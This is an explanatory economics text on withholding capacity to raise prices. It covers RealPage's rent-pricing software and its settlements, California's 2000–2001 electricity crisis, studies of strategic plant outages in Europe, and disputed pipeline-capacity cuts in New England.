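President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers (2024) estimated a cost of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, for each flat using the software, much larger than Calder-Wang and Kim's $25. Its total for 2023 was $3.8 billion, which implies about 4.5 million flats. The implied average rent is about $1,750, so neither higher rents nor a larger number of flats explains most of the gap between the two estimates.

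The Council assumed that users of each program coordinated, citing Calder-Wang and Kim's earlier work, and calculated how much this would add to rents. It used average rents and software use for whole metropolitan areas, not individual buildings, which may explain much of the difference. The $70 is therefore an estimate of what coordination would cost if it occurred, and adds no evidence that it did. The Council considers its total a lower bound, because other landlords can also charge more when users of the software raise rents.

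### Settlements and a state ban

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that it had helped landlords avoid competing on rent. The Justice Department (2025) also accused RealPage of monopolizing, or trying to monopolize, the market for rent-pricing software. It alleged that RealPage collected so much private data from landlords that other software firms could not compete without doing the same.

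The two sides proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, RealPage agreed to:

- train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old;
- stop modelling geographic effects for areas smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned rents between competing users;
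- stop surveying the market for competitively sensitive information;
- keep private data and pricing strategies out of its meetings about the software;
- accept a court-appointed monitor.

Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, notes that the proposed settlement included no fine or finding of wrongdoing and needed a court's approval.

These terms restrict the program's data and some of its features, but not its objective. A landlord with enough apartments in one area could still use it to maximize its own revenue and leave some of them empty. Doane and colleagues object that the restrictions could even raise rents, because landlords need recent local data to see when rivals have empty apartments and undercut them.

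New York went further and banned landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses data from two or more owners or managers. Newsday reports that the ban covers recommendations on rents, renewal terms and "ideal occupancy levels". It would therefore cover advice to run a building at 95% occupancy if the software used several landlords' data, but not if it used only that building's data. The ban was due to take effect on 15 December 2025. RealPage sued in November, arguing that the ban violated the right to free speech.

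In September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge thought RealPage "marginally" likely to win its free-speech claim. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that the order blocks only part of the law, and that by late October RealPage was opposing New York's request for the court to reconsider.

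Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court approved settlements in the case in October 2026. The total of nearly $360 million equals about three and a half months of the extra markup that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate.

The settlements left open whether the software raised rents. Five attorneys general can still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not damages for residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. One of them, the District of Columbia's, was due to take a separate case to a jury on 29 March 2027, but a judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

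## California's power plants in 2000 and 2001

Economists can calculate the cost of running a power plant much more directly than the cost to a landlord of one more tenancy, which Calder-Wang and Kim had to infer. This is because US utilities reported to regulators for decades how much fuel each plant burned, and fuel prices are public. When wholesale electricity in California became four to five times as expensive in the summer of 2000, economists could compare its price with the cost of generating it and look up which plants had stood idle.

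California opened its wholesale electricity market to competition in April 1998. The state's three large utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants to AES, Reliant, Duke, Dynegy and Southern (later Mirant), and bought power back from them. Each of the five companies owned 16% to 22% of the fossil-fuelled capacity in the market. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the output of a one-megawatt (MW) plant running for an hour. On the main exchange, it cost about $30 on average in 1998 and 1999, $132 in June 2000 and $386 that December.

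### One price for every plant

Puller's *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market* describes the day-ahead auction in which most of the power was traded. For each hour of the following day, sellers stated how much they would supply at each price, and buyers stated how much they would take. The exchange found the price at which the two totals matched and paid it to every seller whose offer it accepted, including those who had asked for much less. Economists call this a uniform-price auction. A separate body, the Independent System Operator, ran the grid and a smaller real-time market that kept supply and demand in balance.

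A company with one small plant does best in such an auction by asking for exactly what the plant costs to run. If the auction price is higher, the plant earns the difference, and if it is lower, the plant stays off and avoids a loss. A company with many plants must also consider that its offer for one plant may change the price it receives for all the others.

Buyers could do little to resist a high price. Hieronymus, Henderson and Berry (2002), in *Market Power Analysis of the Electricity Generation Sector*, point out that most customers' meters record only total monthly consumption, so a supplier cannot charge them more for an expensive hour. California had also frozen retail prices at a level that left the utilities about $60 per MWh for the power itself. The utilities had to supply whatever their customers used, and storing electricity was too expensive for them to stock up.

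If one company had owned every plant, almost nothing but a price cap would have limited what it could charge. With several companies, the limit is what it costs rivals to run their spare plants. On a mild night, many plants with similar costs are idle and available. On a hot afternoon, nearly every plant is already running, and the next one available may cost twice as much to run as the last one turned on.

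### Idling one plant out of five

Suppose a company owns five 100 MW units, each of which costs $40 per MWh to run. At a market price of $60, the company runs all five and earns $20 on each of 500 MWh, or $10,000 an hour. If it idles one unit, a competitor's plant that costs $90 per MWh has to run instead, and the market price rises to $90. The company then earns $50 on each of 400 MWh, or $20,000 an hour.

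Idling the unit gives up $2,000 of profit, so the owner gains if the price rises by more than $5. The owner of a single 100 MW unit would have kept it running, so idling the unit counts as withholding under the small-seller test.

Now suppose the company had already sold 400 MW under forward contracts, which fix the price in advance, here at $60.

| Profit per hour | All five units run (price $60) | One unit idle (price $90) |
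|---|---|---|
| Nothing sold in advance | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 400 MW sold in advance at $60 | $10,000 | $8,000 |

With the contracts in place, idling the unit loses $2,000, so the company now maximizes profit by running it. The company receives $60 per MWh for the 400 MWh under contract regardless of the auction price, and with the unit off it has no other power to sell at $90. At these prices, idling stops being profitable once the company has sold more than 333 of its 500 MW in advance.

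The effects on everyone else are much larger than the company's gain. If buyers take 30,000 MWh at the market price, an extra $30 per MWh costs them $900,000 for that hour, nearly all of which goes to other sellers. Everyone still gets electricity, unlike the guests priced out of the 150-room hotel, so the deadweight loss is the extra production cost. A plant that costs $90 per MWh has replaced one that costs $40, which wastes $5,000.

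Joskow and Kahn (2002), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior in California's Wholesale Electricity Market*, worked a similar example with cost estimates for June 2000. A company with 3,000 MW idles half of it without any agreement with its rivals, which all offer their plants at cost. When demand is high, the price rises by $36 per MWh and the company gains $42,750 an hour. When demand is lower, idling the same 1,500 MW raises the price by only $3 per MWh and the company loses $3,000 an hour.

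### What a competitive market would have charged

Prices would have risen in 2000 even without withholding. Natural gas had become more expensive, demand had grown, and neighbouring states had less power to sell. Plants around Los Angeles also needed permits for the nitrogen oxides they emitted, and the permit price rose from a dollar or two per pound early in the year to about $35 in late August.

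To separate these causes from market power, Joskow and Kahn estimated what the price would have been if every company had offered its plants at cost. They ranked the gas-fired plants by the cost of fuel, permits and maintenance that depends on use. They valued permits at the market price even if a company had received them free, because it could have sold them. They also reduced each gas plant's capacity by 6% to 13% to allow for ordinary breakdowns. They then added nuclear, hydroelectric and wind power, and imports, which would shrink somewhat if the California price were lower. They divided each month into 100 levels of demand and took the cost of the last plant needed at each level as the competitive price.

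| 2000 | Average actual price | Competitive benchmark | Share of price above benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | $120 | $67 | 44% |
| July | $106 | $63 | 40% |
| August | $166 | $105 | 37% |
| September | $115 | $89 | 23% |

Even in a perfectly competitive market, the price in August 2000 would have been about three times what buyers had paid a year earlier. This competitive benchmark was $105 for August, and it would have been $68 with the 1999 level of imports. In May, the actual price was below the benchmark, so Joskow and Kahn found no market power in that month.

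Their benchmark does not account for the price caps then in force, which fell from $750 to $500 in July and to $250 in August. The caps held actual prices down in many hours, so the gap between actual and benchmark prices is probably smaller than it would have been without the caps.

### Plants that stood idle at high prices

A price above cost does not prove that anyone withheld power, because the price can also rise above the cost of the most expensive plant when every plant is running at full capacity and buyers still want more. In that case, though, no plant should be idle.

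Joskow and Kahn looked at hours when the price was high enough to cover the costs of nearly all gas-fired plants. They found 96 such hours in June 2000 when transmission lines from the south to the north of the state were not congested. They used public emissions records and dispatch data to compare what each company's plants produced with what they could have produced. The difference, called the output gap, averaged 3,913 MW in southern California, more than a third of the four companies' capacity there.

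| Company, southern California, June 2000 | Capacity (MW) | Average output (MW) | Share idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES/Williams | 3,967 | 2,735 | 31% |
| Dynegy | 2,834 | 1,492 | 47% |
| Reliant | 3,790 | 2,492 | 34% |
| Duke | 717 | 675 | 6% |

The grid operator pays some plants to stand by for emergencies, which could account for at most 1,326 MW of the gap, leaving about 2,600 MW. In northern California, where Mirant had most of its plants, the standby requirement was large enough to explain all the idle capacity, so Joskow and Kahn drew no conclusion about withholding there.

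Duke had apparently sold about 90% of its potential output in advance, so it had little to gain from a higher price. As expected, its plants across the state ran at 97% of capacity in the same hours. AES had also signed a long-term contract, but it had in effect rented its plants to the energy trader Williams, which decided how much they produced and could profit when the market price rose. Such a contract passes the incentive to withhold from the plant owner to the trader. Williams later settled with federal regulators over alleged withholding in the spring of 2000.

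Breakdowns might also explain the gap, so Joskow and Kahn first counted a unit as available only if it was producing some power in that hour. This reduced the June gap to 1,770 MW, of which standby duty could explain all but about 440 MW. By the same test, standby duty could explain the entire August gap. When they counted any unit that had run that day or the day before, the June gap was 2,806 MW, of which about 1,480 MW remained unexplained.

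Much of the case for withholding therefore depends on whether units that were switched off completely could have run. If breakdowns caused all the idle capacity beyond standby duty, the outage rate in the south would have been 24% in June and 15% in August, compared with a historical average of about 7.5% for similar plants.

### Where $9 billion went

In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) also compared actual prices with a competitive benchmark, but they had access to the grid operator's confidential data and covered every hour from June 1998 to October 2000. For each hour, they simulated random plant breakdowns 100 times and averaged the results. They used offers that traders had submitted to the grid operator to estimate how imports would respond to a lower price.

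They then divided what buyers paid into three parts. Production cost is the least it would have cost to generate the power. Competitive rent is what cheaper plants earn in a uniform-price auction even when nobody withholds, such as the $20 per MWh that the five-unit company makes at a price of $60. They attributed the rest to market power.

| June to October, $ million | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
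| Production cost in a competitive market | 715 | 950 | 2,428 |
| Competitive rent | 532 | 708 | 2,101 |
| Market power | 425 | 382 | 4,448 |
| Total payments | 1,672 | 2,041 | 8,977 |

Market power accounts for $4,448 million of the payments in summer 2000, which is half of the total, and for 59% of the increase since the previous summer. About $347 million of this covered the extra cost of using expensive plants and imports in place of cheaper plants that were not running. Sellers kept the rest, so withholding transferred far more money than it wasted, as in the five-unit example.

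Even the $347 million estimate is uncertain. If importers bid above their costs, part of it was profit rather than waste. But it leaves out the losses of customers who had agreed to cut their electricity use in emergencies and had to do so 20 times between January and October 2000, and it stops before the blackouts of 2001.

Total demand in late summer was only 6% higher in 2000 than in 1999, but imports fell by almost half, and the average output required from the state's own fossil-fuelled plants rose from 5,690 MW to 10,007 MW. Borenstein and colleagues found that the percentage markup at any given level of demand on these plants was much the same in both years. In 2000, however, demand on them was in the range where idling a plant is profitable for far more hours, and the same percentage markup on a higher cost brought in more dollars.

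The method attributes every departure from the competitive price to market power, even those caused by mistakes or badly designed rules. One way to check it is to look at months when companies should have little power over the price. From December to April, when demand is low and winter rain refills the reservoirs, the estimated markup was below 2% in both years. If the benchmark had left out some large cost of running plants, winter prices should have been well above it too.

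Southern California Edison, one of the utilities that had to buy this power, commissioned Joskow and Kahn's research. Its interest in the result does not seem to have inflated their estimate of how much market power raised prices. They estimated higher competitive prices than Borenstein and colleagues did for each month from June to September 2000, so they attributed less of the actual price to market power.

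### Whether the companies acted together

The five companies bid in the same auction every day, knew roughly what each other's plants cost to run, and until October 2000 could see most plants' output on a website in real time. These conditions favor tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without any agreement.

Puller tested for it using the hour from 5 to 6 p.m. each day from 1998 to 2000. He worked out how much demand remained for the five companies after all other suppliers had sold their power. He then calculated three prices for each day. The lowest is the competitive price, and the highest is the price that would maximize the five companies' joint profit. The Cournot price lies between them. It is the Nash equilibrium price, which results when each company chooses the output that is most profitable for itself, given what the others produce.

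A single formula covers all three cases:

(p − c)/p = θ × s/e

Here p is the price, c is marginal cost, s is a company's share of the five companies' sales, and e is the elasticity of the demand facing all five together. The number θ is 0 if the company ignores its effect on the price, 1 if it chooses its output taking the other companies' output as fixed, as in the Cournot model, and 5 if five equal-sized companies act as one.

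The elasticity e was 2.38 from July 1998 to April 1999, when four of the companies were in the market, and 0.69 from June to November 2000, when there were five. At the later elasticity, a company with a fifth of the sales, acting alone, would set a price of which 0.2/0.69, or 29%, was markup. If all five had acted as one company, they would have faced an elasticity below 1, and under the marginal revenue rule they would have kept cutting output until demand became more elastic or the price reached the cap.

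Over the whole period, actual prices averaged within about $3 of the Cournot price, $16 above the competitive price and $52 below the joint-profit price. Puller's estimate of θ is 0.97 both before and after the fifth company entered. It rises to 1.54 for June to November 2000. From June to August, actual prices averaged $43 above the Cournot price, still far below the joint-profit price.

The companies may have coordinated a little that summer. Southern and Dynegy have the highest individual estimates of θ, but Dynegy's is probably too high because the data leave out many of its smaller plants. Puller had no data on forward contracts, so if the companies had sold some power in advance, their true θ was higher than he estimates. Still, most of the increase in markups came from the change in demand facing the five companies, and separate decisions by profit-maximizing sellers are enough to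 explain that part. A ban on communication between the companies would have done little to reduce it.

### Harvey and Hogan's objections

In *On the Exercise of Market Power Through Strategic Withholding in California* (2001), Scott Harvey and William Hogan criticized the first version of Joskow and Kahn's study. Joskow and Kahn recount these objections and reply to them in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power* (2001).

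One objection is that running an idle plant might have lost money. A large steam unit burns fuel for hours while starting up, and its owner has to decide whether to start it before knowing the day's prices. Harvey and Hogan cited Alamitos 2, a unit that ran at a loss on 17 June. Joskow and Kahn replied that this was the only such case among 660 in their June data. If companies had left plants idle only because they misjudged demand, they should also have overestimated it more often and run more units at a loss. A very cautious company would also seldom run at a loss, but it would have given up a lot of money in a month with around 100 high-priced hours. Borenstein and colleagues put the cost of all plant start-ups over their 29 months at about $39 million, less than 1% of the payments they attribute to market power.

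Harvey and Hogan also argue that the idle plants may have been broken. Joskow and Kahn respond that whether a fault forces a plant to shut down is partly a matter of judgement. A plant with a small leak can often run for a few more days if its operator accepts the risk, and an operator who gains from a higher price has less reason to do so. But they concede that they cannot prove any particular unit could have run, and write, "All of the outages may have been forced." They argue that the size of the gap shifts the burden of proof to the companies. That rule may be sensible for a regulator who can demand maintenance logs, but it adds no evidence about what was wrong with the plants.

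Emission limits make withholding harder to prove. A plant with an annual emissions limit should save its running hours for the days when power is most valuable, so a unit that stood idle in June might have been held in reserve for August. Joskow and Kahn took this objection more seriously than any other. They limited their reply to June, when companies could not yet have known how high prices would stay.

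After the price cap fell to $250 per MWh on 7 August, some gas turbines could not cover their costs even at the cap, because they needed more than $157 of permits and at least $100 of fuel per MWh. About 400 MW of the idle capacity in August and September may have been off for this reason.

In response to some of the criticism, Joskow and Kahn reduced their allowance for standby capacity from 10% of demand to 3%, modelled demand in finer steps, and looked at real-time prices as well as day-ahead ones. Their estimate of the August gap rose from $44 in the first version to $99 in the reply, which also counted payments for standby capacity, then fell to $61 in the final version. Because the estimates vary this much, no single figure is very reliable, but every version shows a gap in each month from June to September.

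Harvey and Hogan offered no estimate of their own for the competitive price, and Joskow and Kahn criticize them for this. Critics do not need one to show that public data are too thin to prove that a particular company withheld power. But their objections are weaker against the overall pattern, because start-up costs and breakdowns do not readily explain why markups vanished in winter, or why Duke, which had sold its power in advance, kept its plants running. Duke is only one company, however, and it may have been better at maintenance.

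### Promises to sell in advance

Three regional markets offer a broader test of forward contracts than Duke does. In *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition*, Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia (2007) compared the summer 1999 markets in California, New England and PJM, which covered Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. Based on ownership concentration alone, PJM should have had the worst problem and California the mildest.

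The three markets differed in how much power sellers had committed in advance to supply. Utilities in PJM had kept their plants and had to supply their own retail customers at fixed prices. Most utilities in New England had sold their plants but signed long-term supply contracts, often with the plants' new owners. California required its utilities to buy in the daily markets, and they had almost no long-term contracts with the new owners of their plants.

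A fixed retail price affects a generating company in the same way as a forward contract. If the company produces q and has already promised r at a fixed price, a higher market price benefits it only on the difference. Its most profitable output satisfies

p + (q − r)(dp/dq) = c

where dp/dq is the (negative) effect of its output on the market price. With r = 0 this is the ordinary marginal revenue rule. When r equals q, the company produces until the price equals its cost, just as a very small seller would. When r exceeds q, the company has to buy the difference and wants the price to be low.

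Bushnell and colleagues simulated hourly prices under perfect competition and Cournot behaviour, with and without these promises. The prices in the table are averages for weekday peak hours.

| Summer 1999 | Concentration index | Output promised in advance | Competitive price | Cournot price with promises | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 620 | almost none | $35 | $45 | $43 |
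| New England | 850 | about 50% | $42 | $55 | $55 |
| PJM | almost 1,400 | about 85% | $35 | $87 | $97 |

In all three markets, the actual price is closer to the Cournot price with promises than to the competitive price. Without the promises, the simulated PJM price reaches the $1,000 cap whenever demand exceeds about half of installed capacity. Production costs in PJM and New England would each have been more than 45% higher without the promises, mainly because expensive imports would have replaced the plants that companies withheld. No market ever ran under those conditions, so these percentages depend heavily on the model.

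Sellers in PJM still had market power despite their promises, and the peak price was nearly three times the competitive price. The promises were spread unevenly. The utility PECO owned 17% of the capacity but supplied only 9% of peak demand, so it still gained from high prices.

In New England, some companies had promised to supply more power than they produced. On September nights and weekends, the typical price was below the estimated competitive price. The simulations suggest this was partly because these companies ran plants at a loss to lower the price of the power they had to buy. A company that maximizes profit can therefore supply too much power or too little, depending on how much it has already agreed to supply.

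Companies may not make such promises on their own. Bushnell and colleagues calculate that the largest PJM companies would each have earned more by promising slightly less output. In California, where companies had made no such promises, they would have gained by promising some output, because rivals would have responded by producing less. But the amounts promised in PJM and New England were largely left over from the transition out of regulation.

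When a contract is signed also matters. In *California's Electricity Crisis*, Joskow (2001) recounts how the state negotiated long-term contracts in early 2001, when prices were near their peak, and reportedly committed itself to about $60 billion. By September, it was bound to pay at least three times the market price. A contract signed during a shortage still removes the seller's reason to withhold capacity, but its fixed price already includes much of what the seller expected to gain.

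### A duty to offer every available plant

FERC, the federal energy regulator, first tried a "soft" cap. From mid-December 2000, a company that charged more than $150 per MWh had to show that its costs justified the price. A generator could avoid this by selling to a trader, who then resold the power and reported the purchase price as a cost. Prices rose to about $400 per MWh.

By then the two largest utilities were paying several times more for power than they could charge their customers. Both were effectively insolvent by January 2001, and the state began buying power in their place. Between November and May, as much as 15,000 MW of capacity was out of service at times. This was about 35% of the capacity in the grid operator's area and roughly double the usual amount out of service. Companies blamed heavy use over the summer and the installation of pollution controls, while state officials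 suspected that the companies were withholding capacity.

On 26 April 2001, FERC imposed a must-offer rule, which required generators to offer all available power they had not already scheduled for delivery. It also capped each generator's offer at its marginal cost whenever reserves fell below 7%. On 18 June it extended the plan to all hours and to spot sales throughout the western states.

The rule needs both parts. With only a duty to offer, the five-unit company could offer its fifth unit at $500 so that it goes unsold, which is economic withholding. With only a cap on offers, it could leave the unit out of the auction, which is physical withholding. If it has to offer the unit at $40, the price stays at $60 and the company earns $10,000. The company can still declare the unit broken, because the duty covers only available plants.

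Joskow reports that prices began to fall in the first week of June 2001 and were back to their pre-crisis level by late August. He credits FERC's plan with ending strategic withholding, but lists it as one of six causes of the decline. The others include much cheaper natural gas, lower electricity use, the return of thousands of megawatts to service, and the opening of some new plants. Power plants also left the Los Angeles-area emissions permit market and instead paid at most $7.50 for each pound of emissions above their limits.

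Prices started falling about two weeks before the wider plan took effect on 20 June, which suggests that other causes started the decline. But the April requirement to offer capacity already applied, and companies may have expected stricter rules. Plants also returned to service, but their owners could have been obeying the order or finishing repairs.

Lower demand and extra supply would also have weakened the incentive to withhold, even without a new rule. In Joskow and Kahn's example, idling half the company's capacity was profitable only when demand was high. Joskow noted in September that there had been almost no supply emergencies since the June order, so the rule had hardly been tested under the conditions in which withholding is most profitable.

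## Outages reported at high prices, and unused pipeline capacity

FERC's must-offer rule relied on owners to report which of their plants could run. A plant with a burst boiler tube looks the same to an outsider as one that its owner is keeping off the market, because neither produces power and both owners give a technical reason. Joskow and Kahn could not tell the two apart for any particular unit in California.

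Later studies examine many outages to see whether owners report more failures when the price of electricity is high. A high price does not make a boiler tube burst, so if reports are more frequent at high prices, some of them may have an economic cause.

### Failure messages in Sweden

Swedish producers sell their power on the Nord Pool exchange. They have to publish an "Urgent Market Message" when a plant's output changes by more than 100 MW for more than an hour. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk (2019), in *Strategic Withholding through Production Failures*, collected these messages and counted those that announced an unplanned loss of production.

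Genuine failures also tend to coincide with high prices, because losing a plant reduces supply and raises the price. To avoid this problem, Fogelberg and Lazarczyk used only the price changes that temperature and precipitation could predict. Economists call variables used this way instruments. Cold weather raises prices by increasing demand for heating, while rain and snow lower them by filling hydroelectric reservoirs. Power companies can't control the weather, and plant failures don't affect it.

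A €1 price increase raised the number of reported failures by 5.2% for gas-fired plants and 6.3% for oil-fired ones. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk calculate that, at this rate, a €15 increase would almost double the number of reported failures for oil-fired plants.

Gas and oil plants are expensive to run, so they are the last to be used and the cheapest to withhold. In the California example, the company gave up $2,000 an hour by idling a unit that cost $40 per MWh to run. If the unit had cost $55 per MWh, the company would have given up only $500 an hour.

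However, Sweden uses very little gas and oil for electricity. *Understanding the Relation between Wind Power Output and Strategic Withholding*, a student thesis (Stålhök and Örnéus, 2023), puts the fossil-free share at almost 98%. A large percentage increase in failures at the fossil-fuel plants may therefore amount to only a few messages, and the estimate does not show how much those failures cost buyers.

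### Plants that run more also break more

High prices can also lead to more failures without any withholding, because plants run for more hours when electricity is expensive. Suppose ten oil-fired units each break down once per 500 hours of operation on average. Together they would average one failure in a mild month when each runs for 50 hours, and four in a cold month when each runs for 200.

Using the weather as an instrument does not solve this problem, because a cold week raises both the price and the hours that oil plants run. A study would also need to account for how heavily each plant had been used, or compare owners who had different reasons to want a high price.

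Bergler, Heim and Hüschelrath (2017) studied power plant failures in Germany and Austria, which they divided into strategic and non-strategic. Higher prices were associated with more unusable capacity at marginal plants, but only for strategic failures. Wear from running plants hard should have increased both kinds, so the result supports withholding as the explanation, if they classified the failures correctly.

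Stålhök and Örnéus compared how a company's own wind farms and those of other companies affected failures at its other plants. Wind power costs almost nothing to produce, so on windy days the price falls and other plants run less. If wear explained the failures, they should be rarer on windy days, no matter who owns the turbines. But when a company's own turbines are producing a lot, it has more electricity to sell at the market price, so it gains more from idling another of its plants to raise that price.

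The researchers estimated wind output from local wind speeds and the capacity of each company's turbines. Companies reported more failures when their own turbines produced more, and fewer when other companies' turbines did. Wear doesn't easily explain the first result, but a storm near a company's wind farms might also damage its other plants.

### The same plant in different hours

A company's incentive to withhold capacity can change from hour to hour because of its forward contracts. Xu, Sánchez Canales and colleagues (2025), in *Market power abuse in wholesale electricity markets*, point out that German producers usually sell a constant amount of power for a whole month or year, while their output rises and falls with demand.

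Suppose a company has sold 1,000 MW in advance for every hour of the month. On a weekday evening it would normally produce 1,400 MW and sell the extra 400 MW at the market price of €80 per MWh. If it idles a 100 MW unit that costs €60 per MWh to run and the price rises to €90, it gains €3,000 an hour on the 300 MW it still sells at the market price and loses the €2,000 profit the idle unit would have made. It nets €1,000 an hour, or €10 for each megawatt withheld.

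On a Sunday night the same company would normally produce 700 MW and buy the other 300 MW it needs at €50. If it runs the €60 unit at a loss and the price falls to €40, it spends €6,000 running the unit and €8,000 buying the remaining 200 MW. That is €1,000 less than the €15,000 it would have paid for 300 MW.

Xu and colleagues looked for both kinds of behaviour at 40 German coal, lignite and gas units from 2019 to 2024. They first calculated when each unit would have run if its owner had taken the price as given, allowing for fuel, start-up costs and reported outages. They then estimated how much the owner would have gained in each hour by withholding a megawatt or by adding one at a loss. Finally, they checked whether units departed from the competitive schedule more often when the gain was larger.

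For each extra euro of profit from withholding a megawatt, a unit was about 1% more likely to be idle when it should have been running. For each extra euro of profit from adding a megawatt at a loss, a unit was about 0.3% more likely to be running when it should have been idle. Companies do not publish their contracts, so these figures depend on estimates of how much power each had sold in advance.

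Wear cannot explain these results, because Xu and colleagues excluded every hour in which the owner had reported the unit unavailable. This also excluded any hours in which an owner falsely reported a breakdown, so the study gives evidence of withholding only when companies had not reported an outage, and it does not test whether the outage reports were true.

### The E.ON case

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, investigated E.ON, one of Germany's largest power companies. It suspected that E.ON had kept available plants off the wholesale market to raise the price, and had discouraged other companies from building new plants. It also suspected that E.ON's grid business had favoured the group's own plants when buying the power that keeps supply and demand in balance.

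E.ON offered to sell about 5,000 MW of generating capacity and its high-voltage transmission network. On 26 November 2008 the European Commission made that commitment binding and closed the case. EU law allows it to do this without deciding whether a company broke the rules. The decision therefore did not settle whether E.ON had withheld power, or whether any particular plant could have run when it stood idle.

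Selling some of its plants reduces a company's incentive to withhold, without anyone having to prove that an outage was false, but the company may have to sell many of them. In the California example, the owner of five units gained $10,000 an hour by idling one. An owner with two of those units would still gain $1,000 an hour if idling one had the same effect on the price. The sale also does little good if the buyer already owns many plants in the same market.

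### Unused space in a gas pipeline

A dispute arose in New England over space in the Algonquin pipeline, one of two major pipelines that bring natural gas to the region. About half of the region's electricity comes from gas. Power plants mostly buy gas at short notice, while local gas utilities reserve pipeline space years ahead because they have to supply homes on the coldest days. On milder days, the utilities can use their spare space to bring in gas to sell, or let someone else use the space.

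A utility must schedule by 1 p.m. how much gas it wants delivered over the 24 hours that begin at 9 a.m. the next day. On the Algonquin pipeline, it can revise that amount every hour until the delivery period ends. In *Vertical Market Power in Interconnected Natural Gas and Electricity Markets* (2017), Marks, Mason and colleagues examined three years of these schedules for all 117 delivery points on the pipeline.

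At most points, utilities made small changes in either direction during the last few hours. At ten points, they consistently made large cuts in the last three hours, too late for anyone else to use the pipeline capacity. Two companies operated all ten points, and Power Magazine's *FERC Finds No Evidence of Gas Withholding in New England* names them as Avangrid and Eversource.

Late cuts across the pipeline averaged nearly 50,000 MMBtu a day (an MMBtu is a million British thermal units of energy). They exceeded 100,000 MMBtu on 37 days. That amount is about 7% of the pipeline's capacity and 28% of the gas it usually delivered to power plants.

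Both companies also owned power plants, most of which did not burn gas. When gas becomes more expensive, owners of gas-fired plants bid higher in the electricity auction, and every plant that runs receives the higher price. The gas utilities could keep little of the money from selling spare pipeline space. Connecticut, where most of the late cuts occurred, required them to return 99% of that money to their customers.

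Suppose a Connecticut utility could sell its spare pipeline space on a cold day for $100,000, of which it would keep $1,000. One of the two companies owned about 77 MW of wind power that it could sell at the market price. If the electricity price rose by $41 per MWh, roughly the increase that Marks and colleagues estimate for the winter of 2013–14, those turbines would earn about $25,000 more a day at a third of full output. The company would then earn more by leaving the space unused than by selling it.

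The other company's motive is less clear. It owned much more generating capacity, but regulators guaranteed it a fixed return on all of that capacity, so higher electricity prices did not directly raise its profit. Marks and colleagues suggest that higher prices might have helped it keep expensive plants in use.

### What the late cuts may have cost

To estimate the effect on prices, Marks and colleagues first measured how much gas power plants bought at different prices. They found an elasticity of about 0.27. With demand that insensitive to price, 10% more gas would lower the price by about 30%. They then calculated what each day's price would have been if the supply had included the gas that could have used the cancelled space. Finally, they simulated the region's electricity auctions at the lower gas price, using generators' bids from similar days when gas was cheaper.

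The researchers concluded that the unused space raised the average gas price by 38% and the average electricity price by about $10 per MWh, or 20%. Electricity customers paid an extra $3.6 billion over three years, with a 95% confidence interval of $3.2 billion to $4.1 billion. They paid about half of that in the unusually cold winter of 2013–14.

The confidence interval reflects uncertainty about gas demand and generators' bids, but not the possibility that other sellers would have brought in less gas if the two utilities had released their pipeline space. As in California, most of the money was a transfer, in this case from electricity customers to generators and their fuel suppliers. The deadweight loss, which includes the extra cost of burning oil instead of gas, would be much smaller.

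### Spare space for a cold night

Eversource rejected the study as inaccurate and defamatory, and demanded that the Environmental Defense Fund, the advocacy group that had worked on it, stop making the claims. Its consultants, Levitan & Associates, argued that a gas utility has to keep enough gas available in case the weather suddenly turns cold or suppliers fail to deliver. On this view, the unused pipeline capacity was a reserve that a utility with no power plants would also have kept.

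Other utilities' records offer a way to check this. Avangrid and Eversource, like several other companies on the pipeline, held "no-notice" contracts, which let a utility raise or lower its deliveries at any time without a penalty. Marks and colleagues identify the companies only by letter, and A and B are the two that made the large cuts.

| Company | Average change in last three hours (MMBtu a day) | Power plants owned (MW) | No-notice contracts (MMBtu) |
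|---|---|---|---|
| A | −41,506 | 232 | 39,200 |
| B | −8,832 | 1,177 | 105,100 |
| G | +17 | 116 | 19,700 |
| J | +177 | 10 | 167,100 |
| K | +298 | 0 | 44,300 |

Company J held more no-notice contracts than A and B combined but owned almost no power plants. It made no large cuts, which suggests that a utility could supply its customers reliably without booking so much extra space. Company G fits the theory less well because it had both contracts and power plants but also made no late cuts.

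Marks and colleagues also argue that A and B had no need to overbook, since their contracts already let them request more gas at any time. But if the pipeline must meet those requests, it may be unable to promise the same capacity to a power plant, even when the utility books less at the start. Marks and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the companies' intentions or rule out excessive caution.

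In February 2018, FERC (2018) announced that its staff had found no evidence of anticompetitive withholding on the pipeline. According to Power Magazine, the staff had examined public and private data and called the study "flawed". Connecticut's state regulator also found "no evidence", according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Connecticut PURA*.

FERC's access to private data gives its conclusion some weight. But as Utility Dive noted, the agency gave no further details of its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it thought the utilities needed the space, thought nobody else could have used it, or found an error in the price estimates. The Environmental Defense Fund stood by the study. Its energy policy director argues in Oil & Energy's *FERC Shows Its Hand* that the late cuts cost electricity users billions of dollars "whether intentional or not".

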